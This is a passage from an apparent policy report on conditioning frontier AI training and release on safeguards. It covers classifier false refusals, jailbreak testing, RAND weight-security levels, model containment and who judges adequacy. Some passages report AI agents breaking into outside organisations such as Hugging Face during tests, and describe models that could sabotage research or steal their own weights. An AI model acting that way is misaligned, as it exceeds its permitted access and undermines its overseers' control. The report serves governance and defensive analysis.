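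### The cost of false refusals

Stronger protections are easy to build if the developer is willing to lose legitimate users. The first deployable version of Anthropic's classifiers raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and, according to Anthropic, computing costs by 23.7%. In a December 2025 trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the production version refused 0.05% of requests. Some of those requests were presumably real attempts at misuse, so the rate of mistaken refusals was somewhat lower.

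A false refusal rate averaged over all users can hide a higher rate among working scientists. When Anthropic retrained a classifier in its test of rapid repairs, false refusals on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. The company thought that adding harmless biology examples to the training data would fix this. If a requirement measures only resistance to attack, a developer could meet it by blocking biology altogether. A cap on false refusals prevents this, provided that the developer measures them among working scientists as well as across all users.

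### How the requirement fails

Protections that pass a test can fail later. The prototype withstood 3,000 hours of attacks without a universal jailbreak, but attackers then found four that defeated a later system of the same basic design. Each jailbreak took an average of 27 hours by their own estimates. Differences between the systems may explain some of this, but attackers had also improved, and Davies expects them to keep improving. A passing result should therefore count only for a limited time. Anthropic committed to reviewing its case for the ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year, and to taking corrective action within 30 days of learning of a change that materially weakened that case.

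That commitment does not specify when the developer must withdraw the model. Anthropic's examples of corrective action were stronger classifiers, larger bounties and better infrastructure, but not withdrawal. A rule for a safeguard-conditioned pause needs a time limit for fixing known weaknesses, after which the developer suspends access to the dangerous ability until the repair works. The rule should also cover classifier outages, because Anthropic considered a model answering with no classifier worse than a jailbreak. It can require the model to stop answering until the classifier is back.

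Publishing a model's weights removes most of the layers of protection. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the model's refusals and switch off any accompanying classifier, and the developer can no longer ban users or repair a weakness. Anthropic warned in a footnote to its standard that the required attack tests might be difficult or impossible to pass for a model whose weights are published, or one that untrusted users can fine-tune without checks. Filtering the training data might eventually let a model with published weights pass the tests, since the protection would be part of the weights. The UK AI Security Institute has seen early evidence that filtering can work, but does not yet know how precisely it can remove dangerous knowledge while leaving useful knowledge intact.

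Tiered access fails when the developer exempts too many customers. Staff at each exempt organisation might misuse the model, and somebody might steal the organisation's access keys. Suppose each organisation has a 0.5% chance per year of leaking its access. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then about 5% with ten exempt organisations and about 63% with 200. The ASL-3 standard requires the controls on trusted users to give assurance equivalent to that of the safeguards they replace, which becomes harder to show as the list grows. A developer can limit the damage by lifting only the classifiers that block a customer's work, and by ending each exemption on a fixed date unless the customer reapplies.

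## Specifying the required security for model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can bypass its misuse protections as easily as someone who downloads published weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the thief would be free of the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that encourage companies to deploy their models carefully. Running the stolen model costs little compared with building it. RAND (2024) cited a reported $78 million for training GPT-4 and estimated that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, a thief could generate a billion tokens for under $5,000.

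Weight security needs its own trigger because a developer cannot recall stolen weights, and because theft can happen as soon as the weights exist, so security added on release day may be months late. For a model that reaches High in biology and chemistry, OpenAI requires security controls during development but misuse protections only before external deployment. For a model that reaches High in AI self-improvement, security controls are the only safeguard it requires.

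### RAND's five security levels

RAND grades security by the attackers that a system can probably stop. It also lists the measures it considers the minimum for each level, including all the measures from the levels below.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Typical measures added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access controls, standard commercial security products |
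| SL2 | Professionals making untargeted or moderate-effort attacks | Weights kept encrypted and only on servers, logs of sensitive actions, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of the weights while in use |
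| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A storage network with no outside connection, supervised access for everyone, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence |

The hardware limit at SL4 works because the file is so large:

days needed to copy the weights = size of the weights / data allowed out per day

Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and the service sends its users a billion words a day, or about six gigabytes of text. Hardware that limits outgoing data to ten gigabytes a day would leave enough room for the service, but a thief who used the whole allowance would need 200 days to copy the weights. With a limit of one terabyte a day, the theft would take two days. The delay helps only if someone notices the traffic. RAND's experts disagreed about such limits, with some calling them extremely useful and others calling them ineffective and harmful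 to legitimate work. Anthropic included them in its ASL-3 measures and expected them to become low enough that stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had compromised much of its network.

A rule that requires only "SL3" leaves several things unspecified. RAND wrote that its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and a company could adopt every SL3 measure while a forgotten copy of the weights sat on a poorly protected server. RAND also assessed attackers' abilities as of 2024. As attackers get better tools, the same defences may meet only a lower level, so a rule should require regular reassessment.

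A requirement to "probably stop" an attack also needs to specify a probability. RAND's estimates of what attackers can do apply to a single operation. If a system stops 95% of the operations it is built to withstand, and ten such operations target it independently in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%.

RAND interviewed 32 experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. They disagreed about the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others considered cutting access that far unnecessary or impractical.

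### What the developers' standards ask for

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard also specifies which attackers the company must defend against. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic must be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal the weights, including attempts by criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and employees. The standard covers state programmes only if they use broad, untargeted techniques rather than new methods of attack. This is close to SL3, as were the controls Anthropic planned in October 2024, such as approval by several people for access to the weights, fake weights as bait, and sweeps of its premises for listening devices. The paper criticised Anthropic for not setting a measurable target for how well these protections must work.

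OpenAI's standard for High describes attackers only as "external and internal adversaries". The practices it lists include strict limits on access, layered defences, approval of critical changes by several people, and independent audits. RAND puts several of these practices at SL1, so a company could follow much of the list without being able to stop a criminal syndicate. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, concluded that nobody can evaluate a company's security level from principles of this kind. OpenAI may well do more than the list requires, but outsiders can't tell from the framework.

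At the Critical capability level, the required security controls may not yet be specified. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its model Astra.

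Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced fixed lists of controls for future models with recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that each developer make a strong argument that theft of its model would not significantly raise the risk of catastrophe. The table compares the standards. Anthropic itself named SL4, and the other levels are approximate matches.

| Standard | Attackers it covers | Closest RAND level |
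|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 before 14 May 2025 | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, untargeted state programmes, nearly all employees | SL3 |
| ASL-3 from 14 May 2025 | The same, but without employees who can get access to systems that process the weights | SL3 for outsiders, lower for insiders |
| Anthropic's 2026 recommendation for models that help make known weapons | Individuals and small teams that steal opportunistically | SL2 |
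| Anthropic's 2026 recommendation for models that help make novel weapons | Well-resourced, expert teams | SL4 |
| Anthropic's 2026 recommendation for models that automate research | Teams backed by leading states, and insiders with the highest level of access | SL4 |
| OpenAI, High | Unspecified external and internal adversaries | Unclear |
| OpenAI, Critical | Unspecified in the 2025 framework | None |

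For models that help make known weapons, the 2026 recommendation is less strict than ASL-3 was, though Anthropic plans to keep its own protections at ASL-3 or better. The SL4 recommendations cover the strongest plausible attackers outside any credible safety regime, so two countries that joined such a regime would not have to defend their models against each other. A drafter who copies this clause should say who decides whether a regime is credible, since that decision could lower the required security by a whole level.

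### The change to ASL-3 in May 2025

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 as the first model under the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic changed which insiders the standard covered. The old wording explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new wording excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders separately, so an employee no longer had to be working for a state to fall outside the standard. A sophisticated insider was anyone who had standing access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access.

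Critics objected that Anthropic had lowered a requirement just before it had to meet it, and that nobody outside the company knew how many employees the exclusion covered or which systems counted as processing the weights. Anthropic called the change a "minor revision" in its public list of changes. Others later asked about staff at the cloud companies whose data centres hold the weights. Anthropic's deputy head of security replied briefly that the May change had addressed the concern, but the critics were still unsure whether the company counted people at other firms as insiders.

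The short edit may have removed much of the protection. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a major risk, and reducing that risk is a central aim of SL3. The employees Anthropic excluded are also the ones best placed to steal the weights. In the company's favour, administrators are much harder to stop than outsiders, and it had planned to end standing high-privilege access to the weights. Those controls would restrain the excluded employees even though the standard did not require protection against them.

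A rule can limit this kind of change by capping the number of people it excludes. It can also hold each model to the version of the standard in force when its testing began.

Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the May policy did not publicly define ASL-4, despite Anthropic's 2023 promise to do so. Employees and outsiders therefore could not tell what security the next level would require.

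### How long SL4 and SL5 would take

Lisa Thiergart, who co-wrote a draft standard for SL5, estimated in a talk titled *Security* that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that a few might have started on SL4. She noted that no developer states its level publicly.

Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place on its own and at reasonable cost. SL4 would be more burdensome, largely because it would make work less convenient. RAND wrote that developers would have to reduce the number of ways into the system until they could check nearly all of them by hand, and might have to rearrange their data centres. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies.

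The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) assumes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people who work for years with up to $1 billion. It calls for disconnecting the whole development network from the outside world. The weights stay in enclaves, each in a single facility, and large transfers between enclaves travel on encrypted physical media, which might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. The AI chips also need new security features, which take years to develop. For example, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor to keep the host computer out of their memory, whereas the draft calls for each AI chip to enforce this itself.

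The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group behind the draft, wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months once they have prepared. This preparation greatly changes the timing of a pause. If ability doubles every four months and a developer needs two years to build the security, ability grows 64-fold before the security is ready, so work would have to start when the model is at less than 2% of the threshold. If the buildings and chips are ready and only the six-month switch remains, the developer would have to start it when the model reaches 35% of the threshold. A rule for SL5 should therefore require preparation years before any model comes close to the threshold.

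In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, it quoted RAND's verdict on SL5 to argue that one company might be unable to put in place the safeguards at Anthropic's higher levels without collective action. The argument is strong for SL5, but Anthropic's own recommendations for the industry stop at roughly SL4, which RAND did not call impossible. SL4 is still hard for a company to reach alone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that companies may need advice and support from intelligence agencies at the upper end of SL4 as well as at SL5. One reason is that a private employer may not be able to investigate its staff thoroughly enough without classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers, a question Thiergart and colleagues leave open.

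No level of weight security blocks every way to copy a model's abilities. RAND's list of attacks includes distillation, training a second model to copy the first one's answers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (RAND, 2026) covers the methods used to build models, which a person can pass on in a short conversation. Stealing those methods could help a rival train a comparable model, so pausing over weight security cannot guarantee that the dangerous ability stays with one developer.

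### Theft and containment

Drafters now use "containment" to mean keeping a running model from acting outside the environment in which its developer tests or trains it, by restricting its internet access, its passwords and the files it can change. Anthropic's 2023 policy used the word for protecting model weights against theft, so a rule should define it.

A developer can protect a model's weights from theft and still fail to contain the model, or the reverse. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent can do this kind of damage without its weights being copied or moved. An employee with a copy of the weights could leak them even if the model is well contained. Some measures help with both problems. For example, a limit on outgoing data slows both a thief stealing the weights and a model trying to copy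 itself out.

OpenAI's 2025 framework put theft under security controls and containment under safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developer did not intend. For models with High cybersecurity capability, it required the misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI also proposed "canary" tests, in which a model tries to get past weakened versions of the company's controls. If the model fails, the full controls are more likely to hold.

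The July attack and the evidence about Astra led OpenAI to require containment much earlier in a model's life. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced stronger monitoring, alignment and containment across all stages of training. The company also tightened the controls on its research environments. It was uncertain at the time whether the change would last. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* described the test as whether OpenAI's next framework would make these emergency safeguards permanent.

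Others had already begun to treat models as possible insiders. Anthropic's 2026 policy includes a plan to log all critical development work and search the logs for worrying behaviour by people and AI systems. Thiergart and colleagues classify a model that sabotages research or steals its own weights as a distinct kind of insider threat. Their first draft has no measures specifically for this threat, but they expect the defences against state attackers to cover much of the problem.

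A safeguard-conditioned pause should test theft protection and containment separately. A developer with weak theft protection should not train a model with the dangerous ability. If only containment is weak, the developer might still store the model safely, but it should not let the model operate tools that could reach outside systems.

### Checking a claim that the public cannot see in full

Publishing a detailed security plan would help attackers, and RAND's SL4 measures include keeping the system's sensitive details secret. An assessor therefore needs private access to the evidence and a public statement specific enough to be shown false. That statement can safely say which attackers the developer claims to stop, which groups that claim excludes and how many people are in them, when the last test took place, and whether any serious findings remain unfixed.

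Anthropic's 2026 policy provides one example of private access. An outside reviewer with no financial interest in the company receives a nearly complete version of its risk report and publishes an assessment of the reasoning and the redactions. Anthropic requires this only when the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need. Reading the report would not reveal an undeclared copy of the weights, so the assessor also has to inspect the company's systems.

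| Claim | Evidence to request | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Few people can reach the weights | Access records, checked against the staff list | Unlisted accounts, or contractors missing from the count |
| Every copy is protected | An inventory that the assessor checks by searching storage | A copy that the inventory omits |
| Outgoing data is limited | A supervised attempt to send out a large dummy file | The file leaves, or nobody responds to the alarm |
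| Insiders cannot take the file alone | An exercise in which a tester gets an ordinary employee's access | The tester gets the file without a second person's approval |
| The model cannot leave its test environment | Canary tests, and attacks on the environment by outside experts | The model or a tester reaches an outside system |

Independent audits, which OpenAI requires at High, can confirm that controls exist and that staff use them. Red teams, testers who attack the system with permission, can assess whether those controls would stop a particular attacker. At SL3, RAND asks for an elite outside team with substantial funding, access to the design and code, and scope to test insider attacks. The assessor should see the terms of the exercise as well as the result. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for research and practice, warns that companies often give these teams too little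 money, restrict what they may attack, or do not require anyone to fix the problems they find. If a team fails to steal the weights in two weeks with the research network off limits, the result provides very little evidence that the company meets SL3.

Commercial testers cannot fully test a claim to SL5, the top of the scale. *AI Security Priorities* reports that they can generally imitate criminals and insiders, and some leading cyber-capable institutions, but that none can fully simulate the best-resourced states. An assessor can reject an SL5 claim if a commercial team breaks in, but would probably need testers from a government agency with experience of state-level operations to accept one. The absence of a known theft is weak evidence at this level, since RAND found that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them.

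## Choosing what stops: release, internal use or training

Withholding a model from customers makes up for weak classifiers but does not make poorly protected weights harder to steal. A rule therefore has to specify which activity stops when a given safeguard is missing. The options range from blocking a few abilities in a model already released to barring the developer from training anything more capable.

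### Five things a rule can stop

| What stops | Risk it removes | Risk it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Access to some abilities | Most public misuse of those abilities | Jailbreaks, misuse by exempt customers, accidents in internal use, theft |
| Release of the model | Misuse by customers | Accidents and misuse inside the company, theft |
| Release and internal deployment | Also most harm from daily use inside the company | Accidents during tests, theft |
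| Training of this model | Further growth in its abilities, and accidents during training | Theft and misuse of the version that already exists |
| Training of more capable models | Theft, misuse and accidents involving the developer's future models | Every risk from its existing models, and from other developers' models |

The narrowest option is to release the model but block its high-risk answers, which works only if the developer already has good classifiers. Anthropic did this in June 2026 with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Quartz (2026) described the two as sharing the same architecture and differing mainly in their output controls. Fable 5, the public version, has classifiers that block answers in high-risk areas such as cybersecurity. Vetted organisations get Mythos 5, which has fewer of these blocks. The public model still has the dangerous ability, so a developer whose classifiers are the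 missing safeguard has to withhold the whole model.

A bar on release leaves the model running inside the company. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins at outside organisations by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, all disclosed between July and September 2026. The models were being tested at the time, so a bar on release would not have prevented the break-ins. A bar on internal deployment probably wouldn't have either, because developers test models before deploying them to staff. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats research as a separate stage from internal deployment and relies on sandboxes (closed-off test environments) to contain models during it. A rule that bars internal use should therefore state which tests may continue and in what environment.

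Each of the first three options includes the one before it. A training halt doesn't include any of them, because a developer can stop training its next model and keep selling the current one.

Drafters also have to define what counts as training. Pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for completing tasks. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), advances in reasoning let the company improve its models "sometimes without major new training runs". A rule that halted only pretraining would not stop those improvements. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

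### What the frameworks stop

The table compares four developers' commitments. The wording for Google DeepMind and Meta comes from the compilation that METR published in December 2025.

| Developer and threshold | What stops | Key wording |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Deployment | "do not deploy" until the risks are "sufficiently minimized" |
| OpenAI, Critical | Development, if safeguards are missing | safeguards required "during development, irrespective of deployment plans" |
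| Google DeepMind, Critical Capability Levels | Deployment and development, by METR's count | levels at which models may pose heightened risk "absent mitigation measures" |
| Meta, critical | Development | "will stop development" if the model "cannot be mitigated" |
| Anthropic, 2023 policy | Training | "commits" to pausing |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Nothing unconditionally | the earlier commitment to pause is gone |

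According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI usually uses "deploy" to mean external release, but for High cybersecurity capability the term probably also covers large-scale internal use. A High rating in AI self-improvement triggers only security controls, so weak misuse protections would not delay the release of a model that is High in that category alone.

At the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development but does not say that development must stop without them. It explicitly requires a halt only while the Critical security controls remain unspecified. A drafter who also wants missing containment to trigger a halt should write that into the containment requirement.

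Meta's verb is the plainest of the four, but it applies only when the risk "cannot be mitigated". If a safeguard is missing but could be built in six weeks, the risk can still be mitigated, so on a literal reading Meta could go on developing a model at its critical threshold while it built the safeguard. A rule that stops work whenever the safeguard is "not in place" would not allow this.

METR found that three of the twelve published frameworks, those of Amazon, xAI and Naver, had conditions for halting deployment but none for halting development. Amazon and xAI also promise to protect their model weights, but their frameworks don't require them to halt development if that protection falls short. Magic's and NVIDIA's frameworks have conditions for halting development but not deployment.

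### The case for stopping release only

People who would misuse a model need access to it. Withholding the model prevents a novice from using it to get help with a pathogen, and gives the developer time to repair its classifiers. As long as nobody steals the weights, halting training would add no protection against this kind of misuse. This argument does not apply to accidents such as the break-ins of 2026, in which no customer took part.

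Safeguard research also needs a model to work on. Testers can't measure how well classifiers protect a model until it exists, and they may miss new forms of misbehaviour if they study only weaker models. This is a good reason to let a developer finish a model and keep it inside the company under tight limits, but a weaker reason to let the developer start the next one, because there is usually plenty of unfinished safety work on its existing models. A halt can also free people to do that work. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of staff from training and related teams to security, alignment and monitoring, and was moving well over 100 more.

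Supporters also argue that barring release sets a developer back less, since the developer can keep improving the model and using it for research while it waits. The setback can still be large. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. A short delay to training could easily set a developer back less than that.

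Barring a model's release may set a country back less than it sets back the company. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. They learn from released American models, partly by distillation, so if American companies held their models for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new material and the gap might not shrink. These are one analyst's estimates, and they depend on the withheld models staying out of rivals' hands. Rivals also steal weights and pick up ideas from researchers' conversations, according to ChinaTalk, and a release bar does not prevent either.

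### The case for stopping training

A thief can copy a model's weights before release, so the safest course for a developer with inadequate security is not to train the model. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argued for slowing American development on related grounds, since Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil and worse models and algorithms to steal.

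A halt that begins after a model has crossed the threshold comes too late to prevent theft of that model, because the dangerous version is already in storage. The developer has to stop earlier or start later. If it can estimate how long training will take to reach the threshold, the necessary delay is:

delay before training starts = time needed to finish the security − training time before the threshold

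Suppose a training run lasts 16 weeks, the model should reach the threshold after ten, and the required security will take another 16 weeks to finish. A developer that delays the start should wait six weeks, so that the security is ready when the model is expected to reach the threshold. It could instead start at once, pause after ten weeks of training and resume six weeks later. Training would finish in week 22 either way. Pausing partway leaves a model just below the threshold in storage with unfinished security, but it lets the developer test what the model can do. Delaying the start leaves less to steal but relies on a forecast of when the model will reach the threshold. If that happened after seven weeks of training instead of ten, the dangerous weights would exist three weeks before the security was ready. A developer that starts late therefore still needs to test the model during training.

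The second reason to halt training is the risk from internal use. In August 2026, OpenAI pointed to the growing risks of developing and testing models internally. During reinforcement learning, a model may use tools and take many actions, so an accident can happen before anyone has decided whether to deploy it. OpenAI halted some of its training workloads that summer for this reason. If containment is the only gap, a developer can remove most of the danger by stopping only the runs in which a model can reach outside systems, and can continue pretraining on stored text.

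The third reason is that a finished model creates pressure to release it. The developer has already paid for it, and its commercial value falls as rivals catch up. Amodei estimated that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a model held for longer than that may no longer lead when it goes on sale. Developers have sometimes resisted this pressure. Anthropic held Mythos for four months, and OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 over its researchers' safety concerns. Neither case shows that a company would wait a year. A training halt also creates pressure, because expensive chips may stand idle.

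Training halts face a stronger objection from international competition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first, though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The objection is strongest against a halt with no foreseeable end and much weaker against a halt of several weeks for named security work. ChinaTalk concluded that even restrictions on American companies' computing power or research methods would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. One reason is that each step up in ability takes several times as much computing power, so giving up a large share of its computing power sets a company back by less than that share suggests.

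A training halt is also harder to check from outside than a release halt, because anyone can see whether a model is on sale, but only people with access to the company's systems can see whether a run has started.

Barring release is enough when the missing safeguard is one against misuse and the weights are secure. When weight security is missing, the rule must require training to stop before the model reaches the threshold.

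### Anthropic's three holds in November 2026

Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026 described three holds at Anthropic, each with a different cause. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the passages on release and internal use. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes the passage on training.

| Missing or weak safeguard | What Anthropic held back | What went on |
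|---|---|---|
| Misuse classifiers | General release of new frontier models | Training and internal work |
| Monitoring and internal controls | Full internal deployment of one frontier model | Limited use and testing of that model |
| Weight security and alignment | Pretraining of the next model, from November to at least January | Smaller-scale research, and sales of existing models |

The release hold had no fixed length and would last until Anthropic had improved the classifiers, which Amodei wrote were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The training delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic's progress on safety and security by January was unsatisfactory. Some coverage merged the two. Johnson's article attached the six weeks to the release, and The National reported that Anthropic was postponing the release of its next model. In the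 passage that Daily Sabah quotes, the six weeks apply to pretraining.

Only the release hold closely resembles a pause triggered by an unmet safeguard, since the models existed and the company had judged one of their safeguards inadequate. The training delay concerned a model that did not yet exist, so no test could have shown that it had reached a threshold. Amodei called the delay proactive and said that no incident had prompted it. A binding rule could require such a delay by making adequate weight security a condition of starting any training run that the developer expects to pass the threshold.

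The release hold also did not stop all new releases. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* noted that Anthropic had continued to release models in recent months, and Tech Trenches dates the latest updates, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, to 9 November. That is compatible with holding back more capable models, but someone who read only the headline might have expected all releases to stop. A rule should require the developer to tell the regulator which models a hold covers.

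Tech Trenches, a critical blog, objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or would see pretraining begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. The blog acknowledged that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus of 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The company therefore probably postponed something, but the disclosure doesn't establish whether security was adequate when the delay ended. Johnson reports that evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have "employee-like access" to Anthropic's models, so they may be able to check more than the public can.

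The delay probably did little to slow the arrival of more dangerous models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the six weeks would set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought his model slightly underestimated the effect. Anthropic's other research continued, and work done during the delay could improve the delayed run. Amodei, however, called the six weeks "very substantial in a race".

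For weight security, it matters more how much protection Anthropic could add before the new weights existed. Business Today reported that the company had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up restricted computing environments for its most sensitive weights. Six weeks may be enough to finish work of this kind, but would almost certainly be too short to move from SL3 to SL4 if the company had to rearrange its data centres, as RAND thought developers might.

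## Deciding who judges whether safeguards are adequate

Anthropic will end its training delay when it is satisfied with its own progress on safety and security, and OpenAI likewise made its own judgements about Astra. In both cases, the company that has to stop work also decides when its safeguards are adequate to resume. A rule could leave that decision with the developer's safety team, chief executive or board, or give it to an outside evaluator, an accredited auditor or a government body.

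### What the judge has to decide

Whoever judges adequacy has to establish whether the required safeguards exist, whether they work, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outsiders with access to the company's systems and records can check fairly easily whether the safeguards exist. For example, an auditor can confirm that a classifier is running and count the accounts that staff banned last month. Checking whether the safeguards work takes more skill, because testers have to attack them, but two teams can attack the same system and compare results.

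Acceptability is much harder to check. Suppose 20 groups a year seriously try to get a model's help with a weapon, the safeguards fail against 5% of them, and one in ten of the groups that get help goes on to cause a catastrophe. The expected number of catastrophes is then:

20 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.1 per year, or one every ten years

If only two groups a year try, the figure falls to one a century. Testers can estimate the 5% by attacking the model, but they can't learn how many groups are trying. Even if everyone agreed on the estimate of one catastrophe a century, somebody would still have to decide whether the model's benefits justify that risk.

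OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but does not say how much risk is acceptable. If outside testers showed that the safeguards failed against 5% of attackers, OpenAI could accept the finding and still conclude that it had met the requirement. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a developer that states no maximum risk still sets one through its choice of safeguards, but that maximum is hard for outsiders to examine. The developer also has a stake in judging its safeguards adequate because it earns revenue from the model, while people who never use the model share the risk.

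### How OpenAI decides

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, staff write a Capabilities Report on the model's test results and a Safeguards Report. The Safeguards Report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, and the evidence that those safeguards work, and it assesses the remaining risk. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, the senior staff who also decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold.

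OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. It is supposed to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. The chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. The same person appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster", as OpenAI puts it.

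The board's Safety and Security Committee can review these decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse them. But the framework doesn't require the board to approve a release beforehand, so the board may review a model only after its release, when withdrawing it would not undo the answers it had already given.

The main check on leadership is therefore the written record. OpenAI documents the group's reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, within limits for sensitive material. OpenAI also promises to publish its reasons for releasing a model, but its list of things to publish does not include the group's recommendation. A rule could require the developer to disclose every case in which leadership overrode its safety staff. The disclosure need not reveal technical secrets.

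### How Anthropic decides

Under Anthropic's February 2026 policy, the judgement is made in a Risk Report that the company publishes every three to six months. The report covers every public model and any internal model that poses significant additional risk. In it, the company must assess the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Because the reports follow a schedule, Anthropic can release a model between them. If the new model is significantly more capable, the company must publicly discuss how that model changes the report's analysis.

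Anthropic's experts draft the report, and separate internal reviewers look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to develop or deploy. The policy does not say what happens if they disagree. After deciding, they share the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that chooses some of the directors. The report needs approval from the board and the trust only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on comparison with the risks from other companies' models.

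Outside review is required only for heavily redacted reports on highly capable models. Anthropic's own officers, board or trust judge whether a report qualifies, although employees who see the full version can object. The reviewer receives the report within a week after the board does and has 30 days to comment, so its criticism may appear about five weeks after the board gets the report. By then the chief executive and the officer have already made their decision. Anthropic wrote that it would try to schedule the outside review before the board's.

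About once a year, a different outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures. This review does not cover "substantive outcomes", so a company could pass it with weak safeguards as long as it had written and circulated the right reports.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund concluded that under these arrangements Anthropic "will effectively be grading its own homework". They still thought the Risk Reports valuable, because no other frontier developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. They suggested requiring the board's approval before deploying any model above a certain capability level, which would add little burden. Anthropic argued in its defence that no established organisations existed to do broader reviews. Williams and Freund replied that a commitment to work with such organisations would encourage people to create them.

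### How twelve frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which researchers at the non-profit SaferAI published in December 2025, compared the written commitments of twelve developers. The researchers scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses, and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. The researchers published all 780 scores, each with supporting quotations, their reasoning, and suggestions for improvement.

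Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would reach 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from practices at least one competitor had already adopted. The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and matching the best scores would earn 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero, and only Anthropic described such a position in detail.

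Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most frameworks used discretionary language for major actions such as pausing, and did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto. An outside judge can enforce very little in a framework that neither states a risk tolerance nor names a decision-maker.

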